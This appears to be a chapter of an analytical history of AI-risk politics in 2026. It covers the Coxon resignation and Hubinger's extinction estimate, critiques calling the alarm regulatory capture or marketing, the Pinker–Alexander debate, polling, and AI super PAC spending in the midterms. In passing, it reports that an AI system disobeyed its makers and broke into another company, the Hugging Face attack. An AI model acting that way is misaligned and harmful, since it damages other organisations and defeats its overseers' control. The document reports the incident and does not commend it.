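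The comparison is useful because the speaker's job changed while he and his message hardly did. People tend to listen when a senior employee says his own company's product might kill them. However, insiders such as Hinton and Kokotajlo had warned the public before without causing a comparable rush in Congress. One communications adviser told a reporter that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before, although Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified in the Senate in 2023.

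The number was not new either. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate is somewhat more alarming because it covers only the next decade. But few people outside the field had seen such figures. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up and used to work at Google DeepMind, asked where the 10% came from and complained that much of this talk lacked precision. Her complaint is fair, because Hubinger's figure isn't based on a model or a record of past cases.

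Visible incidents probably made the biggest difference between 2023 and 2026. Readers no longer had to imagine an AI system disobeying its makers, because one had just broken into another company. Some specialists changed their minds too. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to argue for prioritizing more immediate harms. He now thinks that rogue AI agents could do serious damage within a year or two, though he still considers extinction too big a leap. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, once doubted Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineering, but he no longer writes code himself. He credits the AI safety community with remarkable foresight about technology, but warns that this does not make its more speculative predictions true.

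Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that many Americans already disliked AI because of job losses, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. Coxon gave them another reason, and CNN, Fox, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED interviewed him within days. The AI safety community had spent years training researchers and had more recently supported social-media creators who could explain the argument. Claims that it paid for the wave of alarm belong with the history of its donors, but its network was at least ready to use the opportunity. Soares already had an appointment in Washington, and the Senate could call on witnesses from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project.

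Nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed, because they all occurred in the same week. The view counts also don't show who spread the post or whether readers believed it.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Critics on the right argued that the leading companies wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety community, accused Amodei of trying to build an "AI cartel" run by people who shared his ideology. It argued that small firms could not afford to comply with new rules, and that companies that had grown without them would "pull the ladder up". It also said the outside evaluators would come from the same San Francisco circle as the companies' own safety staff. Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation, and suggested that safety might be a "Trojan horse" for protecting them.

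Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. An agreement to slow down could also help the leading companies, because if everyone has to stop at the same level, they no longer need to spend so heavily to stay ahead. Competition law normally forbids rivals to make such deals for this reason.

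Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the warnings are older than the companies. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of laboratories under an international body. Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, kept asking how this would help the company raise money, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes.

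Alexander also points to worried experts outside the companies. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are academics, and Bengio has never worked for a major AI developer. Alexander says the same of Hinton, but this is misleading because Hinton worked at Google for about ten years. A financial interest in AI also does not reliably produce alarm, as Alexander's best-known counterexample, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried about extinction.

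This evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to win favourable rules, but it is much weaker evidence about what the rules would do. A sincere person can support a law that happens to enrich his company, and a start-up would pay the same $10 million whatever his motives were. Legislators can address that problem in how they write the law. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 applied mainly to the most expensive models or largest developers, which protects small firms until they try to catch up. Developers of open models have more reason to worry, because they could not meet a requirement to control every copy of a model. Dossier reported that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that warned Congress against broad restrictions on open models. These are large firms, and several profit when others use such models.

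The leading companies have not acted like a cartel either. Brockman supports Leading the Future, a super PAC that helped weaken AI laws in California and New York, while Anthropic backs a group that campaigns for regulation. The capture argument therefore works better as a reason to examine each proposal closely than as an explanation of why people at these companies are afraid.

### Whether the alarm is marketing

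Many people explained Hubinger's post as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. They reasoned that a product that might end the world must be powerful, and therefore worth paying for. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction. Critics also revived the older charge that such talk distracts people from present harms.

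In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending so fast that their finances, rather than safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. They wanted the government to use existing laws instead of panicking. On the right, The Daily Wire complained that news coverage often omitted how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

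Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they receive any shares. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His short stay weakens his authority on Anthropic's culture, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. But it also makes him an odd choice for a marketing campaign. His point about shares does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic.

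For them, the better reply is again historical. The programmer Sean Goedecke pointed out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in this field have believed and written such things since the mid-2000s. Hubinger had no product to sell when he gave his 2022 talk. Mowshowitz adds that current employees, especially at Anthropic, face pressure not to discuss extinction in public, which is why former employees gave most of the interviews that Palisade Research collected. A company that wanted the publicity would presumably encourage its staff to talk. The critics can answer that Anthropic did not disown Hubinger's post, and that Amodei published his essay three days later.

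The results also fit the marketing theory badly, unless the intended customers were investors. Within weeks the companies faced congressional investigations, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, although the attack itself would have caused some of this. Wimbish and Dayen's argument is harder to dismiss. A company that is losing money cannot safely slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it, so it has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together. Either that motive or a real fear of superintelligence would lead to the same essay. Regulators with access to the companies' accounts and internal safety findings could better judge which mattered more.

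Critics also said the warnings did harm, whatever their motive. In April 2026 somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One attack cannot show what drives people to violence, and nobody should suppress a true warning because one reader might respond with a crime. But the attack is a good reason for campaigners to say clearly, as Yudkowsky did in 2023, that they want governments, not individuals, to act.

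### Pinker and Alexander on superintelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the argument itself. Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker replied in an open letter that live debates are too confrontational to help anyone find the truth, and gave four written arguments instead. Alexander agreed about live debates and answered with a letter.

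Pinker's opening argument, as Alexander quotes it, is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He says people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing machine. He adds that an intelligent system is limited by what it knows, and that much knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. On this view, a machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still have no general power over the world.

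Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if nobody can define the word precisely. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He says the same is true of AI models, citing research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between models' scores on benchmarks as varied as grammar and programming. He expects later models to keep improving until even their weakest skills exceed people's. He illustrates the argument with a 2017 parody that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because a snake is longer than a person but not taller, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

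Alexander also points out that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the simple mistakes models then made, such as failing to work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Newer models did overcome them, and Alexander concludes that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop just below the human level.

Alexander has the stronger case on whether intelligence can increase. The benchmark results show that AI abilities have so far risen together, and Pinker's doubts about particular improvements proved wrong. But the single factor comes from tests that researchers can give to a model and mark, so it is little evidence about skills that such tests leave out. It also does not address Pinker's point about experiments. Intelligence alone cannot establish what a new medicine does to patients after ten years. Alexander's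 most striking example, OpenAI's unverified Navier–Stokes proof, comes from mathematics, where experiments matter least.

Pinker's argument is a strong objection to stories in which superintelligence solves every problem overnight, but a weaker one to the claim that AI could become dangerous. An AI system would only need to know enough to overpower people, and it could learn a lot from experiments that people have already done. People who give short deadlines have also made wrong predictions. Cal Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

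### What the polls measured

Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans the same question about AI before and after the events of September. In August, 36% said that AI was having a negative impact on society. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% did, the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. The rise may be real, but it is small for a fortnight in which 69% of people said they had followed the news about a slowdown. The question also does not distinguish concern about extinction from other concerns, such as electricity bills.

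The importance voters attach to AI seems to have changed more. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that it had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Even so, AI ranked 22nd among the 39 issues he tracks, roughly level with crime.

Other polls show how worried people were after Coxon's resignation, but not how much their concern had grown. Public First conducted the most detailed of these polls for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reported its results. The table also includes figures from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

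| Poll of Americans | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 2,064 adults | 13 to 15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
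| Reuters and Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Four days to 20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | Safe development, or staying ahead of other countries | Safe 73%, ahead 23% |
| Economist and YouGov | 18 to 21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
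| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Concerned 73% |
| Shor | Weeks after the resignation | AI could threaten humanity's survival | Very or somewhat likely 64% |
| Shor | Weeks after the resignation | AI will cause widespread job losses in five to ten years | Very or somewhat likely 80% |

Poll results depend on how the question is worded. Support for slowing AI ranges from 48%, when the question mentions the benefits of continuing, to nearly 80% in another poll that Mowshowitz cites, which counted people who wanted to slow or stop it. It is hard to believe that 17% of Americans are almost certain AI will destroy humanity and are carrying on as normal, so some of them were probably expressing a strong dislike of AI.

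News reports also misstated the results of the Politico poll, in which 63% of respondents chose "moderate" or a higher level of risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* said that a third chose "moderate", when the share was 26%. Cumhuriyet also reported that about half of the respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing, which was the critics' most popular explanation.

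YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers the best comparison on extinction, because it covers three years rather than three weeks. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals did, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. The gap began to grow long before Coxon resigned or Trump spoke of a hoax, though the events of September may have widened it.

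In Shor's poll, 80% of people expected job losses and 64% expected a threat to survival. Quinnipiac found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Neither result comes with earlier figures, so they don't show whether opinion changed in September. Data centres and children's use of chatbots were political issues before Coxon resigned. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group that Anthropic backs, told a reporter that supporters of federal regulation would have to decide whether to cover children and liability or only the risk of catastrophe. A bill limited to catastrophe would leave out much of what first turned people against AI.

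## August 2025 to November 2026: donors, super PACs and the midterm elections

From August 2025, investors, AI company staff and AI safety donors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would sit in the next Congress and vote on AI bills. Some of them already funded much of the research, writing and campaigning about AI risk.

### Donors on both sides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported alignment research, the fellows in Washington whom Politico wrote about in 2023, and Transformer. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has its own fortune because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens in 2021 worth about $665 million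 at the time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another long-standing donor.

Some of these donors also have a stake in the industry. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part.

In December 2025 Semafor reported that AI safety donors had also helped to fund reporters at leading newsrooms, through fellowships from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Online creators have received money from the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, and training from Andreessen Horowitz, which is on the other side of the debate.

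The largest sums went into politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million. Much of this money went to party causes unrelated to AI. The table shows the main donations to groups that campaign on AI, most of them taken from Gage's list.

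| Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future, against strict regulation | $25 million each |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, for stricter regulation | $40 million, including $20 million in February 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| AI industry employees, teachers' unions and others | Guardrails Alliance, against AI industry money | $1.65 million announced in October 2026 |

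### Who bought the argument

David Sacks's phrase "doomer industrial complex" sums up the serious complaint that a few rich donors fund researchers who warn about AI, groups that campaign on their findings, fellows who advise Congress and some of the reporters who cover it all. These people quote one another, so they can seem more independent than they are. Sacks, a former White House adviser, is also a venture capitalist and a host of the *All-In* podcast, so he has political and financial reasons to prefer light regulation.

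The records support much of his description. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and even Transformer has complained about the field's dependence on a few funders. But a list of grants cannot show that a donor told anyone what to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about the danger more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made its first large grants on AI, which suggests that concern about AI led to the funding at least as much as the funding led to the concern.

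After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the accusations became more specific. Posts on X claimed that former employees and safety organisations were running a paid campaign to promote left-wing or "globalist" aims, or to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Dossier's charge that Amodei wanted an "AI cartel" was a version of the claim about competition. To show that somebody had paid for the warnings, the accusers would need evidence of a payment or an instruction connected with Coxon's resignation or Evan Hubinger's post, not just grants to organisations that later repeated the warnings.

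Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made the same charge against the other side. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. Each line became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the posts came from accounts tied to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, the White House, *All-In* and other groups opposed to regulation. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

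Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' broken promises, so he too has a side in this argument. His analysis shows that people with a stake in light regulation promoted the backlash, but not that anybody coordinated or paid for it. He searched for accounts spreading the attacks and did not count posts by AI safety groups in the same way. One would also expect a sudden rise after Coxon's resignation if the same news had simply annoyed many people. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry.

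Federal election filings are more reliable evidence than either side's posts because they list a name, date and amount for each donation, but they have large gaps.

### How the two networks work

In May 2025 Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Technology companies had pushed for the clause, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation. In August Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman launched Leading the Future to elect people who would support a single, lighter federal law in place of state laws. Its supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and help China catch up.

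They copied the method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used to reward friends and punish enemies in 2024. Donors give to a lead super PAC, which passes money to one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. These committees then buy adverts. An affiliated nonprofit can also campaign on the issue without naming its donors. Citation Needed, a publication by the independent researcher Molly White, sets out the structure of both networks:

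| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead Public First, which they founded in response to Leading the Future. When Anthropic announced its gift in February 2026, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). White told NPR that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. That fairly describes much of the money, though Brockman, rather than OpenAI, gave to Leading the Future.

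Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of election records for the Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role in campaigns, but if its gift pays for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can spend more of its unrestricted donations on adverts.

The adverts often had little to do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto committees mostly promised to oppose the Trump administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally hinted at their own industries. A voter who liked such an advert was not expressing a view on AI regulation. Overall, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by the time of a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, and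 only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, according to Sledge. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had named him as a target in November 2025. It spent about $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

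Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, on 23 June. That night Lasher addressed the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat and, as Rogelberg (2026) puts it, told them to get lost. He later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Bores, who wrote a state AI law, lost his race for Congress after Leading the Future spent money against him, but the winner also wanted regulation. The group meant to frighten other legislators by making an example of him, and its spending may still have done so. Bores might have lost without that spending, since the campaign supporting him was better funded and he still lost.

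Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, in a news report that the campaign group Encode reposted. He had an interest in saying so, but later events partly supported him. OpenAI employees protested, and in September Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) in Transformer. In October a spokesman for Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said Conway would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

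Hashim and Irwin suggest that Transformer's own reporting helped cause the protests at OpenAI. If so, a publication that AI safety donors fund had some effect on how much the other side could spend.

### Campaigning against AI money itself

Public First wants stricter rules but takes much of its money from people who build AI. Two newer groups object to the industry's power more generally. Shaunna Thomas founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose candidates the industry supports, and the group says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Its donors include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and people who work in the AI industry. The other group, Tomorrow Together, is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. It announced $4 million in spending in October.

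Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates from both parties in competitive districts, Curi (2026) reported that month in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. This makes it harder to dismiss the group as a Democratic front, although nearly all of its general-election targets were Republicans.

The group's budget was small compared with those of the two main networks, but it could use their spending against them. If a committee spends $500,000 on a candidate, opponents can cite that in their adverts. This tactic works only while the industry is unpopular, and it would work against Public First's spending too if voters stopped distinguishing between AI companies.

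### The results in November

Democrats won heavily on 3 November. The best-known race involving AI was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent up to $4.8 million to support the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

The table adds other races in which the networks or Guardrails Alliance took a position.

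| Race | AI groups' positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
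| Colorado, 8th District | Public First for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| California, 11th District | Public First for Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| California, 34th District | Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

A guess based only on party, that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, would have been right about six of these eight candidates. Public First's record is similar. Gage names nine of its general election candidates. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost.

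The Gomez race is the best case for Guardrails Alliance, because a swing to the Democrats does not explain why a Democratic incumbent lost. The group also spent $300,000 to support his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. But Gomez may have been vulnerable for local reasons, and one race is not enough to separate their effect from that of the group's adverts.

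Rutinel and Wiener wrote two of the best-known state laws on AI, in Colorado and California, and will take that experience to Congress. Public First gave another $3 million in October to a committee that supported Wiener, but he had been a well-known state senator for years and might have won without it.

### Why the totals disagree

Published accounts of the money differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they include different things. An independent expenditure is money a group spends on telling people how to vote, without coordinating with a candidate. Groups must report large independent expenditures within a day or two. They report donations, staff costs, polling and transfers later, and their nonprofits may not report some of these at all.

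Before the election, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Leading the Future's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. In its first official report, Leading the Future (2026) disclosed $50.3 million in donations by the end of 2025, and it raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The rest of the $140 million was probably promised donations and money for the nonprofit. Donors don't always keep such promises, and Brockman did not give the second $25 million he had promised.

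After the election, a wire report published by NDTV Profit gave much higher spending totals than the two public trackers, White's Tech Influence Watch and Transformer's tracker.

| Sum | Whose money | What the figure probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| $75.8 million | Leading the Future's three main super PACs, by July | Donations received |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole cycle | Everything it paid out |
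| $27.9 million | Super PACs on the industry's side, to 6 November | Independent expenditures, in Transformer's tracker |
| More than $63 million | Public First, whole cycle | The group's own total |
| $44.4 million | All super PACs in favour of regulation, to 6 November | Independent expenditures, in Transformer's tracker |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on all sides | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats, in Tech Influence Watch |

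The two figures for Leading the Future's spending differ because the larger one includes more than independent expenditures. The network had raised about $76 million and had a little over $20 million left, so it must have spent roughly $55 million. That is close to the wire report's $54 million and about twice the network's independent expenditures. Most of the other spending presumably went on staff, research, general advertising about AI and the network's nonprofit.

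Nobody outside Public First can check its $63 million figure in the same way, because the nonprofit at the centre of the network does not have to name its donors. The figure is well above the total that Transformer's tracker shows for all pro-regulation groups combined. Public First may have included state races, transfers to other committees, and advertising that does not tell people how to vote. It would also have a reason to count generously if it wanted to look powerful.

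Delays in reporting donations can make committees appear to have spent more than they raised. In July, Citation Needed listed Public First's super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed Building the Future, one of the committees that supported Graham, as having spent $2.51 million and raised nothing. The committee's latest report on donations covered the period to 30 September, before it had made most of those payments. Voters in South Carolina therefore chose a senator without an official record of who had paid for some of the adverts they saw.

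Rogelberg reported that two AI companies had spent $27 million on the Bores race. But that total appears to combine the $8 million spent against Bores with about $19 million spent by all of his outside supporters, including groups that did not belong to Public First.

Some errors arise when outlets retell another outlet's reporting. UA.News says that Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint together. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing the same TechCrunch article, says that the group spent more than $1 million against each.

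### Ten out of 17, and 41 out of 48

According to the wire report, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won (59%), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%). Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner at the time. Despite its higher win rate, Leading the Future, the industry's network, lost all three of its competitive races in the general election.

Leading the Future's success rate is high because it mostly supported people who were almost certain to win. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy and uses Fairshake to show how it works. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones,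 but about half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost.

A win rate gives a $50,000 donation to a safe incumbent the same weight as a $5 million campaign in a close race. Weighting each result by the money spent is better, but it still cannot show what would have happened without the money. That would require comparing similar races with and without the adverts, which is difficult because the groups chose their races partly by how they expected them to turn out.

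Leading the Future can reply that winning close races was never its only aim. A member of Congress may take a donor's call even if the donor's money made no difference to the result. The group also has an easier task than its opponents, because it can succeed by blocking bills, while they need to get a new federal law through both chambers, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. The group says it is committed to several election cycles.

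However, there are already signs that financial support does not make politicians agree with their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Jacquez wants more regulation, but Donalds's change of position fits his prediction.

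### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Supporters of regulation have often quoted the 56% figure. But the question, like the one Reuters and Ipsos asked in September, does not separate fear of extinction from other worries, and voters could name several major factors. When the AP Voter Poll asked roughly 80,000 voters to name the country's top issue, most chose the economy or the state of democracy, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

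The best evidence that an AI issue affected voters concerns data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having one built nearby, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans were also opposed and still voted Republican, so for many people the issue did not outweigh party loyalty. CBS also found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to object to a local data centre, so opposition was partly about AI itself.

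Voters also decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning and permission. Cato is a libertarian institute that generally opposes regulation, but its caution is sensible, because a town that wants to approve each new data centre has not necessarily voted against AI. Even so, the near-unanimous result is hard to attribute to the Democratic wave alone, because many of the measures must have needed Republican votes to pass.

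Candidates had noticed the change in mood. No Democratic election advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's summary of Politico. Another 387 attacked large technology companies, and together the adverts cost more than $103 million. That is more than either tracker recorded for all the AI super PACs, so voters probably heard more about AI from candidates' adverts than from those groups.

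According to the same summary, campaigners succeeded by turning the fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children's safety and data centres. This agrees with the message tests and with David Shor's poll, but catastrophe may still have mattered to voters. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called for a ban on superintelligence three weeks before the vote and beat his Republican opponent. But Democrats did well that year, winning even in South Carolina, so nobody can tell whether that position helped him.

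None of these exit polls showed how many people voted mainly because they feared a catastrophe, so politicians could interpret the result as they liked. Greg Casar, who already wanted a ban on superintelligence, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".
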